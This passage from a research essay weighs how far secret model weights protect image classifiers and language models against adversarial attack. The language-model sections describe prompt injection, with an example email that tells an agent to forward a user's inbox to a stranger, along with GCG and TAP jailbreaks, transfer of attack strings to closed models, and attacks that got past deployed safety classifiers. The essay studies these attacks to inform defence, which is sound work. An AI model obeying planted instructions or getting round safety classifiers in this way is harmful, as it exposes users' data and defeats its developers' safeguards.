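Gradient masking doesn't affect Square, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, but other defences do. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. Square's random search keeps a square if it improves the score, so when the score also varies randomly between queries, the attacker keeps some bad squares and discards some good ones.

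Croce and Hein adapted both kinds of attack to randomised models. The white-box attacks averaged 20 gradients at each step. Square averaged 20 scores for each change it tried, which takes longer, so it was limited to 1,000 changes per picture. On the randomised ensemble in the table, AutoAttack succeeded 44.7% of the time and Square 4.6%. Square's shorter search may explain part of that difference.

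The two defences with the largest gaps in the table fail completely once an attacker has the weights. Against the ensemble trained for diversity, Square succeeds on 5% of pictures and AutoAttack succeeds on all of them. An owner who looked only at these numbers might conclude that secrecy protects this model better than any other on the list.

But the size of the gap seems to depend more on the defence than on secrecy. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, eight were over 22 points more accurate under Square than under AutoAttack. These are the same eight whose published robust accuracy AutoAttack lowered by more than 15 points. Weak attacks, both with and without the weights, had made these models look more robust than they were, and only a well-designed attack that used the weights revealed this. A very large gap is therefore a reason to suspect that a model has a weakness that better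 black-box attacks could find. Transfer attacks might already find it, but Croce and Hein didn't run any.

### Is the model safe, or are the attacks immature?

Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is an effective baseline for models that customers reach through a service, and that defences built to resist AutoAttack mostly resist black-box attacks as well. They also tested whether the attacks were limited only by computing. Four times as many search steps raised TREMBA's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 from 3.56% to 5.24%. Four times as much computing on its surrogates did not help BASES, whose success rate went from 2.83% to 2.56%.

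These checks leave out Square, the most successful attack. It was limited to 1,000 queries per picture, a fifth of its limit in AutoAttack, and Djilani and colleagues don't report a longer run at 4/255. In Croce and Hein's tests, which allowed 5,000 queries, Square had 46% as many successes as AutoAttack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 37% in Djilani and colleagues' study. The two networks differ, so we can't attribute the gap to queries alone, but it is what we would expect if 1,000 were too few.

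In principle, an attacker who receives exact scores could close the gap completely by using enough queries to measure the full gradient at every step, then running Auto-PGD as though they had the weights. For 100 steps, this would take about 15 million queries per ImageNet picture (roughly $36,000 at Clarifai's 2018 price) and about 307,000 per CIFAR-10 picture (roughly $740). Few attackers would pay this, and a service that rounds its scores would make the measurements inaccurate. But for attackers who see exact scores, the gap depends on how much they can spend on queries, and better attacks can reduce the amount needed.

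Attackers without the weights also succeed more often when they have a larger perturbation budget. On the defended ResNet-50, TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.56% at 4/255 to 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255. White-box attackers gain from a larger budget too, and Djilani and colleagues don't report AutoAttack at the larger budgets, so it isn't clear whether the gap between the two kinds of attacker widens or narrows. The 3.56% rate applies only to attackers who keep to 4/255, and some attackers, such as someone who puts a sticker on a sign, don't have to keep to that limit.

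Attackers can also use more than one method. Croce and Hein found that attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different pictures, which is why AutoAttack combines four. Djilani and colleagues report each black-box attack separately. On Swin-L, an attacker who tried BASES with robust surrogates and then Square would succeed on at least 12.55% of pictures, and on 21.2% if the two never succeeded on the same picture. The combined attack would therefore trail AutoAttack by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 for Square alone.

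Researchers also seem to have spent less effort on black-box attacks against defended models. Djilani and colleagues complain that other researchers usually develop black-box attacks on undefended networks, with large budgets. Changing the surrogates, without changing the algorithm, improved BASES tenfold on Swin-L. A few years of work on the problem, like the work already done on white-box attacks, would very likely produce better results.

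The gap on adversarially trained ImageNet models is probably real, since 14 different black-box attacks all fell well short of AutoAttack, but it is likely to shrink. Carlini and colleagues warn that failed attacks never prove a defence secure, because an attacker needs only one that works. The warning applies more strongly here because the failed attacks were built for easier targets. A low black-box success rate reflects what current attackers can do with a given budget. AutoAttack's success rate is safer for an owner to plan with, although it too can be too low, as it was for the discontinuous network.

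### Ten pictures instead of one

All these rates are per picture, and many attackers don't care which picture works. Someone who wants to get one forbidden image past a filter can prepare ten and try them all. If each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The table applies this to the defended ResNet-50, using rounded rates. The last column is for an attacker who instead needs three pictures in a row to work.

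| Attacker | One picture | At least one of ten | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights (AutoAttack) | 44% | 99.7% | 8.5% |
| Has scores and 1,000 queries per picture (Square) | 16% | 83% | 0.4% |
| Has only a surrogate (transfer) | 3% | 26% | 0.003% |

An attacker who needs only one success is almost certain to get it with the weights. Without the weights but with query access, the chance falls to about five in six over ten runs of Square, which take at most 10,000 queries, or $24 at Clarifai's old price. A transfer attacker needs to prepare about 57 pictures and submit each once to have the same chance.

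The choice of surrogate matters even more over ten attempts. Against Swin-L, BASES would have about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once with ordinary surrogates and about a 74% chance with robust ones. AutoAttack would have a 95% chance.

The calculation assumes that the attacker uses independently drawn pictures, such as ten unrelated photographs. Ten photographs of the same stop sign would tend to succeed or fail together, and someone who wants to pass as a particular person at a face-recognition gate must imitate that one face. Failed attempts may also alert the owner, who can block the account before the tenth attempt.

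Secrecy protects a model far more when the attacker has to succeed several times in a row. An attacker with the weights gets a single picture through less than three times as often as an attacker with only queries, but gets three in a row through about 21 times as often. An attacker who wants a car's camera to miss a sign has to fool it throughout the car's approach, while one facing an upload filter that allows unlimited retries has to succeed only once.

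## Do the same conclusions hold for large language models?

The conclusions about image classifiers hold only in part for large language models, many of which accept images as well as text. Knowing the weights has so far added little to text attacks, because attacks that use gradients do no better than attacks that use only the model's answers. The weights help more with attacks through images, although recent attacks that work without them have narrowed the difference.

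### Words instead of pixels

People attack language models in two main ways. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) by planting instructions in something it reads. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might read a message containing instructions to forward the inbox's contents to a stranger. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

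An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token (a word or part of one) with another, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a jump. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG (Zou et al., 2023), therefore has to test many replacements by running the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put the number of runs at 256,000 (500 steps of 512 runs each) for a string of only 20 tokens. By comparison, Auto-PGD takes 100 steps to alter a picture with about 150,000 values.

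Text attacks also have no natural perturbation budget (a limit on how much the attacker may change the input), because a malicious request doesn't have to resemble a harmless one. A fair comparison of attacks can therefore keep the model and the goal the same, but not the size of the change.

Success is also harder to measure. A classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can exploit the judge's mistakes, so they checked their own successes by hand. Prompt injections are easier to score because a test can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo does this in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar and a bank account.

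A company that runs a closed model can also use separate classifiers to block suspicious requests and answers. These classifiers protect only the company's service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, or retrain it to stop refusing requests.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The first kind of attack used gradients. The second and third used a language model to write and revise attack texts. The second trained the model by reinforcement learning, and the third used it in a search that built on the best earlier attempts. The fourth kind came from a competition with $20,000 in prizes,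 which over 500 people entered.

| Attacker | What the attacker saw | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The weights | RPO | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers and the probabilities of particular texts | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 98%, 100% and 100% on the first three; also bypassed Data Sentinel |
| Search | Answers, plus the confidence scores of any filter | Eight defences against prompt injection | Over 90% on six, 71% on PIGuard, 76% to 95% on MELON |
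| People | The agent's reasoning, its actions and whether the attack worked | 29 combinations of task, model and defence | At least one person succeeded on each |

RPO, which adds protective text to the model's instructions, is the only defence for which we can directly compare an attack that uses gradients with one that doesn't. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. Both rates are so close to 100% that we can't tell from them how much access to the weights would help an attacker against a stronger defence.

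Nasr and colleagues used search to attack several open-weight models, even though they could have used gradients. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend working with the text directly. With access to an image classifier's weights, experts would start with the gradient.

These attackers had more information than most customers of a commercial service. The reinforcement-learning attack used the probability that the target would produce a given text, and the search used filters' confidence scores. This access is closer to seeing an image classifier's full scores than to seeing only its label. The results therefore support the claim that attackers can succeed without the weights, but not that they can succeed without any inside information.

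Without an added defence, the search succeeded on every AgentDojo task against both Gemini-2.5 Pro, a closed model, and Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The median number of queries to the first success was 13 for Gemini and 14 for Llama. Against GPT-5 Mini, another closed model, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks within a limit of 800 queries, with a median of 58 among those successes. The two closed models differed far more from each other than Gemini did from Llama, so secrecy can't explain why GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack.

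On the 29 combinations tried by both people and the search, people as a group succeeded on all 29, compared with 69% for the search and 75% for the best individual. The comparison favours the group, since up to several hundred people tried each combination while the search ran once. An attacker needed only one successful attempt, but most attempts failed. On GPT-5 Mini without an added defence, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions worked.

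Keeping the design of a defence secret helped somewhat. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and looks for suspicious similarities between the runs. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. That 19-point difference comes from keeping the method secret, not the weights, and anyone can read the method in the published paper.

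### One model attacked both ways

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) makes the comparison that Nasr and colleagues mostly left out. It tests GCG and TAP on the same small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. TAP is a black-box search in which one language model writes attacks and another grades them. Over 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%.

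That is a white-box/black-box gap of minus 21 percentage points. As with image classifiers, a negative gap means that the white-box attack was too weak. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor performance to unstable optimisation when using a reasonable amount of compute. A better way of using the gradient could produce a positive gap, and the experiment does not set an upper limit on its size.

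TAP also used GPT-5, a far more capable model than its target, to write its attack texts, while GCG used only the target's gradient. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable models generally wrote better injections, although some safety-trained models refused to write any. An attacker without the weights can thus make up for some of the missing information by having a capable model write the attack, an option with no counterpart in the attacks on image classifiers.

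TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. This can't be compared directly with the 75% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against GPT-5 Mini, because they used a different model, search and selection of tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a white-box test on GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of its resistance would remain if its weights were released.

### Attack texts made on open models

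Transfer attacks also work on language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues drew attention to this by jailbreaking leading closed models with GCG strings made on open ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that strings made on Vicuna, an open model, raised the measure of harmful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG strings transferred to GPT-3.5 15.5% of the time and to GPT-4 17% of the time. GCG succeeded only 9% of the time against Llama-2, even though it used that model's weights, so the difference between models outweighed whatever advantage the weights gave. Texts from TAP transferred less often than GCG strings, at 7.5% to GPT-3.5 and 9.5% to GPT-4.

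Improved attacks do much better on old targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used a seven-billion-weight version of Vicuna to make a single string that jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time, though its success rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o with strings derived from attacks on three small open models. It counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked, so 45% isn't the chance that a single string succeeds. The 45% was still more than double the rate of the best earlier method with the same number of attempts.

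GPT-5, the newest target in these transfer tests, has resisted attacks better. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports success rates of 44% and 47% on GPT-4.1 for two versions of its attack, but relatively low rates on GPT-5. In many cases GPT-5 began to write a harmful answer and a separate detection layer stopped it, so secret weights explain little of the protection in those cases. Hofer and colleagues found that injections made on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5 at all, although TAP sometimes succeeded by querying it directly.

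Model size may explain some of this. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested whether conversational attacks made without gradients transfer between open models of different sizes. With five attempts allowed, attacks developed on models with 20 and 70 billion weights succeeded up to 24% of the time on a model with 8 billion, while attacks transferred to a model with 120 billion succeeded 2% to 4% of the time. Most of the gradient-made strings above came from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so their failure on GPT-5 is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the largest open models.

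GCG strings can also depend closely on a model's exact weights. *Snare* (2026) proposes a defence that retrains a model through a small add-on. It reports that strings made on the original model hardly ever worked on the retrained one, and vice versa, even though the two shared an architecture and nearly all their weights. An attacker who has last month's weights may therefore have to start again after an update, if the update changes the model as deliberately as this defence does.

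### Pictures that worked on only one model

Gradients become useful again when a language model accepts images, because an attacker can change pixels slightly even when the model replies in words. For a while, this made the gap between attacks with and without access to the weights much larger than it was for text or for ordinary image classifiers.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that read both pictures and text. With the weights, they could always make a picture that jailbroke the model it was made for, within 500 gradient steps. These pictures failed on other models, even those that shared the original model's vision component or language model. Making one picture that jailbroke eight models at once was no harder, but that picture worked no better on models outside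 the eight.

The pictures worked only on near-copies of the models they were made on. When the target had the same starting weights as the surrogate and had trained on additional data, the picture raised the harmfulness score of the target's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate. A picture made on eight models that were all very similar to the target did almost as well as a white-box attack. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had tried hard to make attacks transfer and mostly failed, but they didn't claim that transfer was impossible.

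Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model turns an input x into a list of H internal values, φ(x), and multiplies them by weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second model could compute exactly the same function from a rotated version of the internal values. Any change to x would then affect both models equally, so an attack on the input would transfer perfectly. But an attack that changes the internal values directly would point in the wrong direction in the second model. It would keep a share cos θ of its effect, where θ is the angle by which the rotation turns w. For a random rotation, the average size of that share is about

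√(2 / πH)

Llama-2 7B uses H = 4,096 for each token, so this is about 1.2%, and the attack would push in the wrong direction half the time.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is an input these models share, while a picture acts more like a direct change to the language model's internal values because an adapter converts it into that form. To test this, they created adversarial text strings using two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so text could transfer where pictures had not. They also replaced words with arbitrary internal values, which requires access to the weights. These attacks worked on their source models but almost always failed on others.

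The random rotation is an extreme case, and real models trained on similar data may be better aligned. Later attacks found pictures that transfer between models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues made a single picture using Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each group answered in three test sets.

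| Test set | Source model, no attack | Source model, attacked | Five other models, no attack | Five other models, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 18.4% | 81.6% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 72.7% | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26.2% | 57.3% | 35.1% | 58.5% |

The picture kept between 48% and 75% of its effect on models whose weights the attacker hadn't used, measured by the increase over the rate without an attack. On SafeBench, an older attack succeeded 98% of the time on the source model but averaged 20% on the other five models, half the rate at which they answered with no attack.

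Part of the increase comes from the text that accompanies the picture. On AdvBench, four of the five other models answered about 6% of requests without an attack, about 25% with the altered text alone, and 58% with both the altered text and the picture. The attack was less effective against commercial models. On a milder set of requests, the average share answered by three small ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, rose from 20% to 32%.

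Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to preventing the picture from relying on details that matter to only one model. Their successful pictures contain letter-like shapes, which many models learn to read. This could reconcile the result with Gupta and colleagues' theory, because a shape that many models recognise is closer to shared input than a pattern tuned to one model's internal values.

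*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports an attack that transfers to larger commercial models. Adversarial images made on Qwen-VL succeeded on average 17% of the time on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 6% to 12% for an earlier attack. The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet classifiers.

Attacks transfer much more easily if the attacker only wants the model to misread a picture. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 for attacks in which the attacker chooses what the model should see. Targeted attacks like these used to fail to transfer between image classifiers. A closed model can therefore resist a picture meant to make it help with a crime and still mistake one object for another, which matters more if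 the model is used to check photographs than if it is used to chat.

### Getting past deployed classifiers

Classifiers that guard a commercial service typically reveal only whether they blocked a query. This is less information than a label-only attacker gets from an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and it has made it hard for human attackers to succeed. In one seven-day programme, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one jailbreak that worked on all the test questions.

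*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, reports an automated attack that got past two deployed classifiers while seeing only whether each query was flagged. The attack cost $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier, and cost $210 and took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

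The queries are clearly affordable, at about 50 cents per thousand for Anthropic's classifier and 26 cents for OpenAI's, well below the $2.40 that Clarifai charged in 2018. But the $330 covers only the queries. Davies and colleagues also spent months developing the attack, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with less time. Most of the development work falls on the first attacker, because a finished program can be run again for the price of the queries.

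The exemption from bans matters more, because repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned, according to Davies and colleagues. If a service closed each account after 1,000 such queries, the attack on Anthropic's classifier would need 660 accounts, and each closure would give the owner a chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can find weaknesses in the classifiers without the weights, but not that an outsider could find them before the owner intervened.

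Anthropic has since tested the same attack on its own systems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that it evaded the classifiers on three guarded models for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and lowered the models' performance on ordinary benchmarks by less than 5%. Anthropic's staff presumably didn't risk being banned during the tests either.

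Someone with the classifier's weights could run the whole attack on their own copy, using the classifier's exact scores instead of a yes or no. If the weights are secret, the attacker has to run the attack on the owner's service. That protects the classifier only if the owner monitors the queries and bans the accounts behind them.

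## Can a defence be built on secret weights?

Secret weights can support a defence if other measures deal with the attacks that don't require access to the weights. Secrecy rules out white-box attacks, which are the hardest to resist and the most demanding to prepare for. The owner can then train the model against a narrower set of attacks and lose less accuracy. But a model trained this way may have no resistance if its weights leak.

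### Three layers

PubDef, the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues published in 2023, relies on three layers of protection. Keeping the weights secret stops white-box attacks, and detecting repeated queries or randomising the outputs limits query-based attacks. That leaves transfer attacks, which the owner trains the model to resist. In a conference talk, they compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next one covers them.

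Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who can download any public model for the same task and attack it with full access. The attacker can send finished inputs to the target but can't run a query-based attack on it, and can't train or fine-tune a surrogate model. The researchers argue that training a surrogate takes data and expertise that may cost more than the attack is worth. They add that in tasks such as authentication and malware detection, a single failed attempt can expose the attacker.

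These assumptions exclude some attacks that have worked well. Papernot and colleagues trained a useful substitute for Google's digit classifier with 800 queries. LGV was the most successful transfer attack on the undefended ResNet-50 in Djilani and colleagues' tests. It needs extra training of the surrogate, and it isn't among the 11 attack algorithms used to test PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-financed attacker could train a private surrogate and might bypass the defence.

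### Training against a list of attacks

A white-box attacker can make any change within the perturbation budget. PubDef assumes an attacker who can only choose a public model and an algorithm to run on it. With *s* models and *a* algorithms, there are *s* × *a* possible attacks, and the owner can list them all.

Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender's payoff is the model's accuracy under attack. In a simple version, the defender trains one model against each attack and picks one of these models, possibly at random, to classify each picture. In their example with four public models and one attack algorithm, PGD, the defender gets 73.0% of pictures right if both sides play as well as possible.

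The defender can do better by training a single model against all the attacks together. This means choosing the model f that minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

where E is the average over the training data, L is the model's error, x is an ordinary picture, y is its correct class, xᵢ is the same picture after attack i, and πᵢ is how much the training emphasises that attack. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies in this version of the game, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried giving every attack equal emphasis. The resulting model scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks, at least 17 percentage points more than the simple game's 73.0%.

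PubDef's formula resembles that of ordinary adversarial training, but the altered pictures come from public models and don't depend on the model being trained. Ordinary adversarial training has to attack the model again at every step because the model keeps changing. A model owner using PubDef can prepare all the altered pictures in advance, which roughly halves the computation needed for a 50-epoch training run.

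The owner also does not need to train against every public model. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by training method: normal, adversarial under an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial under an ℓ2 budget, and training to withstand image corruption. Training against one model from each group was enough. On CIFAR-10, training against all 24 public models instead raised accuracy under attack by only about one point, but leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it by 31.7 points. The defence therefore depends on the owner knowing what kinds of surrogate model attackers have.

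### How much accuracy the owner keeps

Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, which gave 264 transfer attacks. They counted only the most successful attack against each defence. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where PubDef was trained against three of the 264 attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
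| Best transfer attack | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |
| Square, 100 queries | 49.9% | 58.4% | 55.1% |
| Square, 1,000 queries | 17.9% | 57.6% | 32.3% |

PubDef loses 1.8 points of ordinary accuracy, compared with 17.4 for adversarial training, and gets 26.8 points more right under the best transfer attack.

That last figure probably overstates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained network seems to be a public ResNet-50 that is also one of the attacker's 24 surrogates. An attack made on that surrogate would effectively be a white-box attack, and the network's 36.2% accuracy is close to the 34.96% that RobustBench lists for such a network under AutoAttack. An owner who adversarially trained a model and kept its weights secret should do better. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, the best transfer attacks lowered the accuracy of defended ImageNet models by about eight points on average.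 A similar drop would leave this network at about 55%, and PubDef would lead by about eight points under attack instead of 27.

The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-10, because the adversarially trained model there isn't one of the surrogates. PubDef scored 88.6% under the best transfer attack, and the adversarially trained model scored 68.8%. Attacks made on several public models at once did no better against PubDef than the best attack made on one.

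PubDef is much weaker against query attacks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries by the Square attack reduce its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to each query raises PubDef's accuracy under Square to 79.8%, but lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%. An adversarially trained model with the same noise scores 78.9% under Square and 85.0% on ordinary pictures. The noise that PubDef needs against queries therefore removes much of its advantage in ordinary accuracy.

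### What a leak would cost

Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attacker who has PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running PGD for enough steps, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would still classify about 35% of ImageNet images correctly.

Whether PubDef is worth that risk depends on how likely a leak is. Suppose the attacker has the weights with probability q, and take 55% as the accuracy of a secret adversarially trained model under transfer attacks. The two defences get the same share of attacked pictures right when

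63(1 − q) = 55(1 − q) + 35q

which gives q = 0.19. If the chance of a leak is below about one in five, PubDef does better on attacked pictures, and above that adversarial training does. The 55% is a rough estimate, so the threshold is rough too.

PubDef does better than adversarial training when most pictures are ordinary. Even if the weights have leaked, when one picture in ten is an attack, PubDef gets 71% of all pictures right, compared with 60% for adversarial training. That may be good enough for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but not for a malware filter, which has to work on the inputs that attackers have altered.

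### One model against two kinds of attacker

PubDef leaves query-based attacks to other layers of defence. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) tried to make one model resist both transfer and query-based attacks by adjusting only ordinary training settings. The most important of these is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

They found that the two aims conflict. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth model, meaning one whose gradient changes quickly as the picture changes. Such a gradient agrees less with a surrogate's, so fewer attacks transfer. But a less smooth model can be easier to fool with queries, because a smaller change may be enough. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that sets a minimum on the size of a successful change δ:

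‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

Here c is how much the attacker must raise the model's loss, g is the gradient at the original picture, and σ measures how sharply the loss curves. With no curvature, the minimum is the required rise divided by the slope. Curvature lowers this minimum, because the slope may get steeper as the attacker moves away from the original picture.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogate models together, and the Square attack had 500 queries per image. The tuned settings come from an automated search over learning rate, batch size and two other hyperparameters.

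| Training | No attack | Transfer | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (the default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Tuned settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Tuned settings, five models on separate data | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training, one model | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning a single model helps a great deal against transfer attacks but very little against query attacks. Splitting the training data among five models and averaging their outputs helps against both. Adversarial training still protects far better, with about the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it takes up to 40 hours of GPU time per model, while the tuned models finished training in fewer epochs than the default ones.

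The method looks less useful on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but cut ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the Square attack from 34% to 12%.

The surrogates in these tests all used default settings. An attacker who knew the owner's settings could train surrogates to match, which might reduce the protection against transfer. The tests don't measure how much an owner gains by hiding how a model was trained.

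### Hiding whether a model is defended

Fenaux and colleagues studied that question using nine transfer attacks and 181 public models, some undefended and some hardened against attack. The attacker and the owner each decide whether to use a defended model, the attacker as a surrogate and the owner as the target. As in Djilani and colleagues' tests, attackers generally did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, so knowing the owner's choice would help them.

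The study compares two games. In one, the owner hides the choice of defence and both sides choose at the same time. In the other, the owner announces the defence and the attacker responds. The attacker doesn't see the target's weights in either game, so the study measures the value of hiding the defence and can't show whether hiding weights helps.

The table shows the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, a refined momentum attack. Each payoff is the share of images that the target model misclassifies, including those it would misclassify without an attack.

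| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces whether the model is defended, the attacker chooses a surrogate to match and gets 58.16% against an undefended model or 36.41% against a defended one. An owner who has to announce the choice will therefore defend the model.

An owner who can hide the choice has a slightly better option. Once the attacker settles on a defended surrogate, the owner would rather use an undefended model, which gets only 34.84% wrong. But if the owner always did that, the attacker would switch to an undefended surrogate. The solution is for the owner to choose at random, using an undefended model with a probability u that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

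58.16u + 30.01(1 − u) = 34.84u + 36.41(1 − u)

This gives u = 0.215. The attacker then succeeds on 36.07% of pictures with either surrogate, so the owner lowers that rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about one picture in 300, by hiding the choice.

Even this small gain comes from the models' ordinary accuracy, not their robustness. Without an attack, the undefended models misclassify 24.22% of pictures and the defended ones 28.34%. VNI-FGSM, run on a defended surrogate, adds 10.62 points to the undefended models' error rate and 8.07 to the defended models'. If the payoffs counted only the errors the attack adds, the owner would always choose a defended model, and hiding the choice would gain nothing.

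Across the nine attacks and two datasets, hiding the choice of model helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. It couldn't have hurt in any of them, because under the rules an owner who announces the choice must pick one type of model, while an owner who hides it can also mix types. A real attacker would also choose the best of the nine attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, hiding the choice helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

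Attackers lose much more if they never consider defended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate, and the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19. But attackers can avoid this mistake without any disclosure from the owner by assuming that the model is defended, an assumption that would be right 78% of the time in the VNI-FGSM example.

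The owner could also publish the odds without losing anything, because only the outcome of each random draw has to stay secret. If everyone knew that the owner used an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the attacker would still get 36.07% with either surrogate.

### What makes a good secret

Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of random draw as a secret. They require a secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets both requirements, because the old draw is useless for the next input. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the owner adds to every output. An attacker who can predict the correct output for some picture can recover the vector by subtracting that prediction from the output they receive.

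Model weights do badly on both tests. Replacing them means training another model, and an attacker can still use the leaked weights as a surrogate for the new one. The owner of a PubDef model could treat the leaked model as one more public model and train the replacement to resist attacks generated from it, but Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test this.

The weights also fail the second test, at least on a strict reading. Each answer from a model reveals some information about its weights, and attacks such as Square and HopSkipJump can make a deep network misclassify inputs without extracting the rest.

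Carlini and colleagues offer these tests for defences that are claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. An owner who admits to relying on secret weights makes a weaker claim. Sitawarin and colleagues, for example, say that PubDef suits only models whose weights can stay secret. Such an owner can still use the tests to see what can go wrong, because a leak would be hard to repair and queries would gradually reveal the secret.

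### Defences with a key

Some researchers have tried to add a secret key, like a cipher's, so that a model could resist attack even if its weights were public. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divide each picture into small blocks and use a key to shuffle the pixel values within each block, flip their bits or encrypt them. They train the model on the transformed pictures. Without the key, an attacker who knows the weights and the method still can't work out what the model will receive.

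Their best version, which uses encryption, classified 92.30% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 91.48% under a PGD attack at 8/255. On ImageNet the figures were 72.18% and 71.43%. If these numbers had held up, the key would have solved the problem with little loss of accuracy.

AprilPyone and Kiya cite the two tests and say that the key passes them. But the owner has to retrain the model to replace the key, so replacing it takes as much work as replacing the weights. They also say that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data. Guessing the key is certainly hopeless, because a block of four by four pixels in three colours has 48 values, which can be arranged in about 10⁶¹ orders.

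Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the key. They put a new, trainable layer in front of the stolen network in place of the secret transformation. Keeping the network's own weights fixed, they trained this layer until the combination classified ordinary pictures correctly:

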